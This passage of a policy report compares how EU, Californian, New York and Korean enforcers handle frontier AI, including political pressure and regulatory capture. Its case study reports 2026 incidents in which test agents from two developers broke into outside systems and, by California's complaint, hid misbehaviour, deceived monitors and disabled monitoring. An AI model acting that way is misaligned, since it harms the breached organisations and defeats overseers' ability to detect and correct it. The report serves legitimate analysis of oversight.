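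In early September 2025, the Commission also briefly postponed fining Google over its advertising business after new American threats. Critics called this a surrender, while some analysts thought it was good strategy, according to *Blackmail or realpolitik?* (Di Sario, 2025). The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion the day after the article appeared.

American pressure increased after the X decision. On 10 December the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained about how the EU was following through on its promises of fair treatment (Bloomberg, *Greer 'Disappointed' in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal*, 2025). Two weeks later, the State Department denied visas to Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge when the X case opened, and to four campaigners against disinformation (Bahgat, *US bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules*, 2025). An official who signs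 a decision against an American developer now has to consider whether she will still be able to visit the United States.

The European Commission (2025) strongly condemned the US visa bans and asked Washington for clarification. Breton called the EU institutions' response "very weak, too weak", according to Bloomberg's *Former EU Official Hit With US Visa Ban* (2025). But the Commission kept the fine, and in July 2026 it approved X's plan for complying with the law (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

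X asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026, the US Justice Department applied to support X in the case and accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach". Regnier replied that the Commission was enforcing its laws "objectively, transparently and with a solid case" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

The Commission's wider record doesn't show whether it goes easier on American companies. By December 2026 it had opened more than a dozen cases under the Digital Services Act and issued 20 preliminary findings of a breach, according to *Soziale Medien* in the German newspaper inSüdthüringen. It had fined three companies: the Chinese-owned retailers AliExpress (€550 million) and Temu (€200 million), and X. The American company received the smallest fine, but three fines for different breaches by companies of different sizes are too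 few to show bias. The Commission says its decisions must stand up in court and that it aims to improve services, not to collect fines. It can cite Meta's promise to cut the steps needed to report illegal content from as many as 20 clicks to two. Meta's promises are now legally binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

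The investigation of X is a harder test. The Commission opened it in January 2026, after users had Grok, the network's built-in chatbot, alter photographs of real people, and had still not decided the case in early December. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that users generated and shared at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. She argues that if the Commission can't secure meaningful consequences where the content is so clearly illegal, it will struggle with risks that people dispute.

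The X case suggests that American pressure can delay the Commission but doesn't necessarily stop it. Delay may be far more dangerous with a frontier model, because misleading checkmarks do harm at a roughly steady rate, while a model that helps people make weapons could cause an irreversible disaster during months of trade negotiations. The Commission's fast interim measures would help only if commissioners were willing to start a dispute with Washington within days. An unnamed EU official told AFP that the bloc might think twice about using its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology.

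### One Korean ministry for promotion and policing

South Korea's AI Basic Act puts national strategy, industrial support and regulation into one law. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours lighter regulation, explains how closely the three are connected. MSIT writes a national AI plan every three years and also enforces the safety rules. A committee under the president approves the plan and reviews the AI budget, which tripled to 10.1 trillion won for 2026. If the committee recommends changing a law, the responsible ministry must plan the change. The president can therefore influence both how much MSIT spends on AI companies and what rules it applies to them.

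ITIF praises the central strategy but objects that the committee has become a "master regulator" without the expertise of the health, finance and transport ministries. It wants regulation left to those ministries. That might reduce the conflict for products such as medical software, but frontier models don't belong to any one sector, so someone would still have to supervise them.

MSIT also has an interest in the success of specific companies. In 2025 it chose five Korean teams, including Naver's and LG's, to build national AI models with public support. Bae Kyung-hoon, who became minister that year, had previously run LG's AI research institute. His experience helps him understand the technology, but any decision he made about LG's models would invite questions about his impartiality.

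The classic precedent is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress expected from 1954 both to encourage private nuclear power and to license the reactors. By the early 1970s, critics accused it of playing down doubts, including those of its own experts, about the emergency systems meant to keep a reactor from melting if its normal cooling failed. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the agency, moving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency.

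The break-up didn't immediately produce a tough regulator, because staff from the old agency's licensing side moved to the new one. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If South Korea moved AI enforcement out of MSIT, it would also need to change who did the work and how superiors judged it.

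The comparison is imperfect because the Atomic Energy Commission promoted the same reactors it licensed, whereas MSIT mostly promotes Korean companies, and most of the developers above the 10^26 threshold are foreign. The ministry could therefore be lenient towards Korean firms and strict with foreign ones. But MSIT also wants foreign investment, and in October 2025 it signed an agreement with OpenAI to explore building data centres in Korea. Supporters of a combined ministry could also argue that officials whose industrial policy depends on public trust in AI have the most to lose from a serious accident.

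Foreign pressure on the ministry comes mainly through trade. In a joint statement with the United States in November 2025, South Korea promised that its laws on digital services would not discriminate against American companies. Few companies fall under Korea's frontier rules, and most of them are American, so even fair enforcement could look like discrimination.

### Elected attorneys general and appointed agency heads

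California's governor can't dismiss the attorney general or order him to drop a lawsuit. The attorney general could enforce SB 53 even if a future governor disliked it, although the governor and legislature control his budget. New York's attorney general is similarly independent of the governor.

In October 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office concluded a year and a half of negotiation with OpenAI over the company's new corporate structure. OpenAI's concessions included promises to prioritise safety and to remain in California (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The promise to remain shows that an attorney general, too, may want to keep a large employer. Thirteen months later, Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate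 safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

Elections create a different bias, because an attorney general who needs votes has a reason to choose cases that people will notice. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced the subpoena about five weeks before the election of 3 November, when the attorney general's office was on the ballot. Bonta filed the lawsuit twelve days after it. The incidents behind the case were serious enough to justify both steps at any time, so the dates alone don't show that the campaign mattered. But a hack that made headlines is more attractive to a candidate than a developer's failure to send Cal OES a quarterly summary, even if the missing summary conceals the greater danger.

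Attorneys general often run for higher office too, which makes them more dependent on donors. Xavier Becerra, a former California attorney general, was the front-runner for governor of the state in September 2026. By then, Meta had given nearly $1.2 million to groups backing him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Becerra backers with business in Sacramento spend tens of millions* (2026). His spokesman said Becerra would not weigh contributions when making policy.

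The governor's choice of agency heads matters because Cal OES, though it cannot impose sanctions, decides whether to pass an incident report to the attorney general and whether a federal reporting rule can replace California's. A governor could use either decision to spare a company, and outsiders might never learn of it because the reports are confidential. No evidence suggests this has happened.

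In New York, the governor appoints the Superintendent of Financial Services, to whom DIGIT reports. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) credits the department with a record of aggressive cybersecurity examinations, which suggests that appointed heads can be tough on powerful firms. If a superintendent is lenient, the attorney general can still act on a press report or a whistleblower's evidence, even if DIGIT raises no concern. Dividing the work between two offices can slow down a case, but a governor who wanted to stop one would have to influence the elected attorney general as well as the appointed superintendent.

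### How developers could capture their enforcers

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They succeed because a few companies each have a lot at stake, while each member of the public loses only a little.

Suppose weak enforcement of SB 53 saved each of seven developers $50 million a year and cost each of California's 39 million residents $15 in extra risk. The public would lose $585 million and the developers would gain $350 million, leaving the state worse off overall. But each developer would be willing to spend millions to get weak enforcement, while a resident with $15 at stake would have little reason to spend even an afternoon opposing it.

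Regulators can be captured without bribery, because an official who learns about frontier models mainly from the people who build them may gradually accept their view of which risks are realistic. The AI Office's compliance dialogues carry this risk because they are private and depend on what companies explain. Under the Commission's guidelines, signatories of the Code of Practice will also receive more trust and fewer information requests than other companies, according to Lawfare. This encourages companies to sign, but the same companies helped to define the behaviour that earns this trust by taking part in the consultations on the Code. The Scientific Panel's independent experts partly offset the companies' influence. California and New York have no comparable panel and rely more on campaign groups and journalists.

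Companies can also influence the politicians who write the laws and set the budgets. Technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million on California races in 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *more moderate Democrats are heading to California's legislature* (2026). Two groups, one funded mostly by Meta and Google and the other mainly by a cryptocurrency billionaire and a venture capitalist, accounted for 30% of all independent spending on legislative races. According to CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026), published before the election, at least 20% of contributions to outside groups came from technology interests.

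Most Democrats these groups supported won, and at least nine business-backed Democrats will enter the legislature. Several Republicans backed by the Meta and Google group lost. The two main groups say they don't campaign on particular issues, though a smaller one that Meta funds openly seeks legislators who are receptive to "AI innovation". The legislature matters to enforcement because it alone can change the definitions in SB 53, and it approves the budgets of Cal OES and the attorney general.

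Developers that favour regulation also make political donations. *Anthropic's $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026), an article on the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy that cites the New York Post, reports that Anthropic gave $900,000 to Democratic committees and voter-turnout efforts just before the election. Anthropic supported SB 53, and its donation may reflect the same views, but the money benefited the party of an attorney general who might have to investigate the company.

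Staff moves between enforcers and developers are harder to avoid in frontier AI than in most industries, because the developers employ so many of the qualified people. The AI Office's contract staff will have to leave after six years at most, and a developer will often be the best-paying employer for their skills. An evaluator who expects to apply for a job at Google in a year may soften a report without realising it. EU rules require former staff to declare new jobs for two years after leaving, and the Commission can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests. Using this power strictly would protect the Office's judgement but make its hiring problems worse.

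### Federal attempts to override the state laws

For California and New York, the most serious outside pressure comes from the federal government. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it (pre-emption). Congress can also forbid states to legislate on a subject. A president can't do either alone but can direct federal lawyers to challenge state laws in court.

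Congress nearly did it in 2025. A budget bill contained a ten-year ban on state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the US attorney general to set up a task force solely to contest the states' AI laws. It also withheld part of the federal money for broadband from any state whose AI rules counted as "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) follows the attempts from there:

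- On 20 March 2026 the White House published a plan for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which only Congress could enact.
- On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a policy statement claiming that federal rules already override conflicting state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency had no such power.
- On 23 July two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

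Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that a draft House bill released in June would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development.

None of these had become law by early December 2026, and no court had endorsed the administration's theory. Federal pressure has still changed what some states do. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's senate that a bill much like SB 53 was "unfixable", and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it. Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May, while the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI were suing over the original. Colorado's politicians may have wanted changes anyway, but a state can give way before any court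 rules against it. California and New York have kept their frontier statutes.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, following the November 2026 elections, and Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, perhaps without Obernolte. Her version would set a federal minimum and override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. For example, a federal deadline of seven days for reporting incidents would override California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour one. Trump could veto such a bill, and the Democrats' 259 House seats are well short of the 290 votes needed to override a veto if every member votes.

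The industry argues for a single standard partly because of cost. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, said at a debate on 1 December that inconsistent rules weigh most on small businesses. That argument is weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act than against broad state AI laws, because the two acts' main duties fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue. At the same event, Fiefia, who opposes a broad federal override, made a better argument for federal control of frontier models. He said that states should keep subjects such as fraud and children's safety, but that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). So far, however, the federal government has proposed displacing the state enforcers without first creating an enforcer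 of its own.

### The argument for political backing

Complete independence can be a disadvantage when a foreign government threatens tariffs, because an enforcer then needs allies who can threaten to retaliate, and a small agency has none. Three days after the X fine, the French Foreign Ministry's *European commission fine against X* (2025) publicly supported the decision. The Commission negotiates trade for the whole EU, so it can resist Washington in ways that no independent AI agency could, but the same people can also give up enforcement in a trade deal. Benifei asked for both political backing and operational independence, which are compatible only if politicians defend the Office without choosing its cases.

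Independence also reduces accountability. Taking a widely used model off the market could disrupt hospitals, banks and thousands of small firms. If the Commission does this wrongly, the European Parliament can question the commissioners and, with a two-thirds vote, force them all out. Californians can vote against their attorney general. An agency whose head nobody can remove is harder to correct, whether it is too cautious or neglects its job.

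EU law also makes a fully independent AI agency difficult to create. In its 1958 Meroni judgment, the Court of Justice held that European institutions may delegate clearly defined executive powers to outside bodies, but not wide discretion. The Court relaxed the rule in 2014, when it upheld the EU financial markets authority's power to ban short selling in an emergency, because the law set precise conditions. The AI Act lets the Commission withdraw a model where "necessary and appropriate". Lawmakers would probably have to replace that phrase with much more detailed criteria before an agency could use the same power.

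German competition law has a compromise that might suit frontier models better. The Federal Cartel Office decides on its own whether a merger harms competition. The economics minister can overrule a ban if the benefits to the wider economy or the public outweigh the harm, but must do so openly and give reasons. Under a similar rule, the AI Office would decide whether a model was too dangerous to stay on the market, and commissioners who wanted to avoid a trade dispute would have to overrule it in public.

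## How enforcers responded to the 2026 hacking incidents by AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies sell their models in all four jurisdictions, so the incidents allow a comparison of how the enforcers responded to the same facts.

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had hacked into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models and datasets, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to a complaint California later filed, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing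 models or applications. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed three organisations' systems during security tests. It found the cases by checking more than 140,000 of its own test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those cases. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported itself, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. No published account mentions an injury, and under California's law that mattered more than the number of agents.

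### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement. Soares reported that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and complained that Europe had responded with silence. OpenAI had already notified the Commission, so the silence was only public, but European companies that feared a similar attack could not have known that.

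In August, the AI Office sent developers general requests for information. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that these covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to Constantin. In the same speech, she mentioned losses of control at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

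The AI Office asked about the hacks themselves later, and accounts differ on when. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. They had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Bloomberg also dates the Commission's questions about the hacks to October. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Office had sent specific questions about the incidents on Friday 6 November. The French technology site KultureGeek reports two requests to each company, which would fit both dates if the November questions followed up on October's.

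The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, which affected Europe, which models were involved and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If she is right, stricter reporting deadlines would not have helped much, because companies can't report escapes they haven't noticed.

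California's lawsuit has since given the Commission a way to check OpenAI's answers. If OpenAI told the Commission about far fewer than 80 incidents, officials could ask why. The numbers might differ for innocent reasons, since California asked about all losses of control in testing, while the Commission was most interested in those that affected Europe. But the AI Act allows fines for misleading answers.

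Both companies replied on 24 November, 18 days after the November questions. Citing anonymous sources familiar with the matter, Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against the companies as early as that month, although the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

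Several news reports had described an investigation since October, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, which it must do before it can impose a fine. These would be the first proceedings against any model developer under the Act, and Bloomberg expects them to increase tensions with Washington. In July, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. The six months end on 2 February 2027, so a decision in January would only just fall within them.

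### Whether the AI Act covers a model still in testing

The companies' best defence is Article 2 of the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The attack on Hugging Face came from experimental versions of OpenAI's models during an internal test, and the Anthropic breaches also happened in tests. Punto Informatico reports that some legal experts therefore conclude the Act didn't apply to these incidents, and Hardwareluxx reports the same doubts.

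The Commission disagrees, but its officials have explained its position in two ways. Its spokesman, Regnier, told AFP that it could enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market, The New Indian Express reported. An unnamed official quoted by Punto Informatico was more cautious. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened in the Hugging Face case.

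The two versions could lead to different outcomes, because any mistake by the developers probably came before the escape. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If Regnier is right, the Commission could examine that failure. If the other official is right, it could act on the attack, but a company might argue that the Act did not yet apply when it planned the test.

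Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, object that the rules don't cover research, testing or development and leave Europeans "unprotected". Benifei's reading deserves attention because he led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. But the four also want new legislation, and a gap in the existing law strengthens their case for it. It would replace the EU's shelved AI liability rules, which would have made it easier to hold providers responsible for harm. Pandit, the Trinity College researcher, shares their concern about liability. He told AFP that the Act requires developers to have dealt with safety risks by the time a model reaches the market, and that other EU laws on cybersecurity and data protection could also apply.

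The Commission's strongest argument rests on Article 55, which requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. If the Act didn't apply before release, the word "development" would be hard to explain. The companies can answer that Article 2 excludes testing from the whole Act, including Article 55. On their reading, "development" would refer to risks that a model on the market carries over from its training, such as a hidden flaw. EU judges try to avoid interpretations that leave part of a law without effect, but the companies' reading still gives "development" some effect, so this principle doesn't settle the dispute.

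Article 2 also makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act does cover. The Act defines this testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and verify that the system complies with the law. Agents that attack a working website are in the real world in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI did not set out to run such a trial on Hugging Face, and a court might hesitate to treat an accident as one.

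The Commission would have a stronger case if any of the agents ran on a model that was already on sale, because the exclusion covers only the period before release. An updated version of such a model might also fall under the Act, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines on GPAI models treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run and count the provider's later development work as part of it. The answer to the Commission's question about which models were involved could therefore determine whether the exclusion applies.

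Timing is a separate problem for a fine. Article 55 already applied in July, when the attack on Hugging Face happened, but the article on fines did not. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights doesn't allow a heavier penalty than the one in force at the time of the offence, and OpenAI could argue that in July there was none. That defence would be much weaker for a breach that continued into August, such as a risk assessment the company had not corrected or an incident it had not reported.

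OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code of Practice. The Code can't widen the scope of the Act, but a signatory will find it awkward to argue that it never had the duties it promised to fulfil. The Commission could not cite such a promise against Meta, which hasn't signed. Acting against the independent evaluators that Virkkunen mentioned would be even harder, because the Act's model duties bind a model's provider, not outside bodies that test it.

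So far the legal doubt hasn't hindered the AI Office much, since both companies answered its questions. It will matter more if the Commission tries to fine them or order changes, because they would have much more reason to fight those measures than an information request.

### Applying California's definition to the attack

Cal OES told legislators on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a critical safety incident. The law's four-clause definition largely supports that view, although the clause on deception leaves some doubt.

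Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or taking them, counts under this clause only if it results in death or bodily injury. IBTimes UK reports that the state alleges OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. Even if the agents had reached the weights, the clause would not cover the incident unless someone had been injured or killed.

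**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which closely matches part of the definition of catastrophic risk. Hugging Face reported access to five datasets, which is far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in the definition. The state could argue that the clause sets a minimum size for the risk but not for the harm, so a small harm from a very dangerous event would be enough. But a risk of mass death "materialising" ordinarily means that many people die.

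**Loss of control.** OpenAI says it lost control of its agents, but this clause also requires death or bodily injury. A developer would have to report an escaped agent that took over a warehouse robot and broke a worker's wrist, but not hundreds of agents that attacked another company for more than two days without injuring anyone. The injury requirement makes reporting depend partly on what an escaped agent happens to attack.

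The deception clause doesn't require harm, but the model must have deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" doesn't count.

That exception doesn't automatically excuse OpenAI or Anthropic. Both were testing hacking skills, and a hacking test isn't designed to make a model deceive its own developer. Deception is harder for the state to prove. An agent that breaks through a barrier has subverted a control, but it has deceived the developer only if it also hid what it was doing, for example by falsifying a log. The Associated Press reports that Bonta's complaint accuses OpenAI's models of concealing their misbehaviour and trying to deceive monitors, but it is not clear how much of this general accusation concerns the Hugging Face attack.

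A later disclosure fits the deception clause better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. The agents were doing ordinary company work rather than being evaluated, and disabling monitoring is close to what the clause describes. The state would still need to show that the agents deceived the company and that their behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Because SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, the public can't tell whether OpenAI reported this to Cal OES.

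Earlier bills in both states defined reportable incidents more broadly. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a model that autonomously did something other than what its user requested, as well as a critical failure of technical controls. The event had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm but did not have to injure anyone. New York's legislature passed a similar definition in 2025, then replaced it in the 2026 amendment with the one California had enacted. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack under either of the earlier definitions.

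Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, considers it a mistake that SB 53 did not cover the hack, Pho reports. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, reversed its position and called for a stronger law, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It's debatable whether a hack that exposed a few datasets meets this definition. The Code of Practice is clearer because its reporting deadlines also cover serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is hurt. By signing it, OpenAI and Anthropic had therefore committed to sending the AI Office reports that SB 53 did not require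 them to send to Cal OES.

### The attorney general's investigation and lawsuit

Bonta didn't need SB 53's definition to act. In September he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and on 30 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models.

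According to a passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state's complaint describes OpenAI's response to the subpoena as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI did acknowledge the 80 incidents to Bonta's investigators. But by the state's account, the subpoena had not yet produced the kind of internal evidence that makes it a stronger tool than a regulator's letter.

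Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and its business arm, and makes two claims:

- OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
- Its unsafe development and testing created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares.

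The attorney general's office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

Neither claim requires an injury, a compute threshold or a critical safety incident. The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's conduct, as well as restitution and any profits the company made from the alleged violations.

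The nuisance claim is more experimental. Courts developed nuisance law for problems such as foul air and blocked roads, although in 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. The paint was still on the walls when that case reached court, whereas OpenAI can argue that it has already fixed the problem. It says it has strengthened its safeguards and created more isolated test environments. The state would answer that the wider danger continues and that nobody outside the company knows its full extent.

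The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But California courts have sometimes counted each misleading message as a separate violation. In 2022, an appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The claim that OpenAI deceived the public might therefore lead to far larger penalties than the claim about the hacking.

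Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. His objection has some basis, because Bonta's suit does not name Anthropic, whereas the AI Office questioned both companies. But Anthropic disclosed three breaches, while OpenAI told the state about more than 80 losses of control. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

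The suit is also evidence of the attorney general's independence. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The state therefore had a financial reason to be lenient, but its attorney general still sued one of the two companies.

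Other states responded with letters. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency from OpenAI about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta and other attorneys general from both parties also wrote to Congress in September asking for federal regulation of large AI models.

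### New York, South Korea and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer had duties under it in 2026 and DIGIT had no incident reports to receive. An earlier start would probably not have changed the outcome, because the Act's definition of a critical safety incident, as IRMI sets it out, has the same four clauses as California's, including the injury requirements and the exception for evaluations. The 72-hour reporting deadline applies only to incidents that meet this definition.

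Once the law takes effect, DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to make large developers report every escape from a test environment, even if no one was hurt. A company could object in court that the legislature deliberately chose a narrower definition, and the legislature's decision to drop the wider one in 2026 would support that objection.

South Korea's AI Basic Act had been in force for six months when OpenAI made its announcement. Its risk-management duties apply even when nobody is injured, so on this point it fits the incidents better than California's law. But MSIT was deferring most investigations during its grace period, and an attack on an American platform that injured nobody does not clearly count as the serious social harm that would justify an exception. The ministry would also have had to show that the systems met the criteria for high-performance AI and that Korean users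 or markets were affected.

A US Federal Trade Commission official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). That month, Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

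### The responses side by side

The last column counts the days from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July.

| Event | Legal hook | Action taken | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic hacks, EU | AI Act: information requests about the duties in Article 55 | Requests reported on 14 October; more questions on 6 November; replies on 24 November | 85, 108 and 126 days |
| OpenAI and Anthropic hacks, EU | AI Act: formal proceedings | Reportedly planned for December or January | More than four months |
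| Hugging Face attack, California | SB 53: definition of a critical safety incident | Cal OES said the attack did not meet the threshold | 20 days |
| Hugging Face attack and other OpenAI incidents, California | Subpoena power; Unfair Competition Law; public nuisance | Subpoena on 30 September; lawsuit on 16 November | 71 and 118 days |
| Same hacks, New York | RAISE Act | None under the act, which was not yet in force | Not applicable |
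| Same hacks, South Korea | AI Basic Act | Grace period deferred most investigations | Not applicable |

The Commission and Bonta formally demanded information within two weeks of each other, but those dates are a poor guide to their relative speed. Bonta had his powers from the first day, while the Commission had to wait until 2 August and was also setting up a new enforcement system. Bonta has publicly accused a company in a lawsuit and now has to prove his case, whereas the Commission has requested information but has not yet accused anyone.

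The Hugging Face attack is enough by itself to prove that SB 53 has a gap. It was the kind of event the law's drafters worried about, an autonomous cyberattack by models outside their developer's control, but Cal OES found that the law did not require a report. The case also shows that an attorney general can use older laws to act when a frontier AI statute doesn't apply. It doesn't show that another attorney general would have sued, because the decision belonged to one elected official and the attack had been in the news for months.

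The case shows much less about how any of these enforcers would handle a catastrophe. The hacks did limited damage, so nobody had to decide within hours whether to take a model off the market. OpenAI and Anthropic also announced the incidents themselves, and an enforcer that can question a company about an incident it has disclosed may still be unable to discover one that it hides. By California's count, OpenAI had at least 53 incidents that it had not made public. Those are a better test of that ability, and the public learned of them only after a subpoena and a lawsuit.
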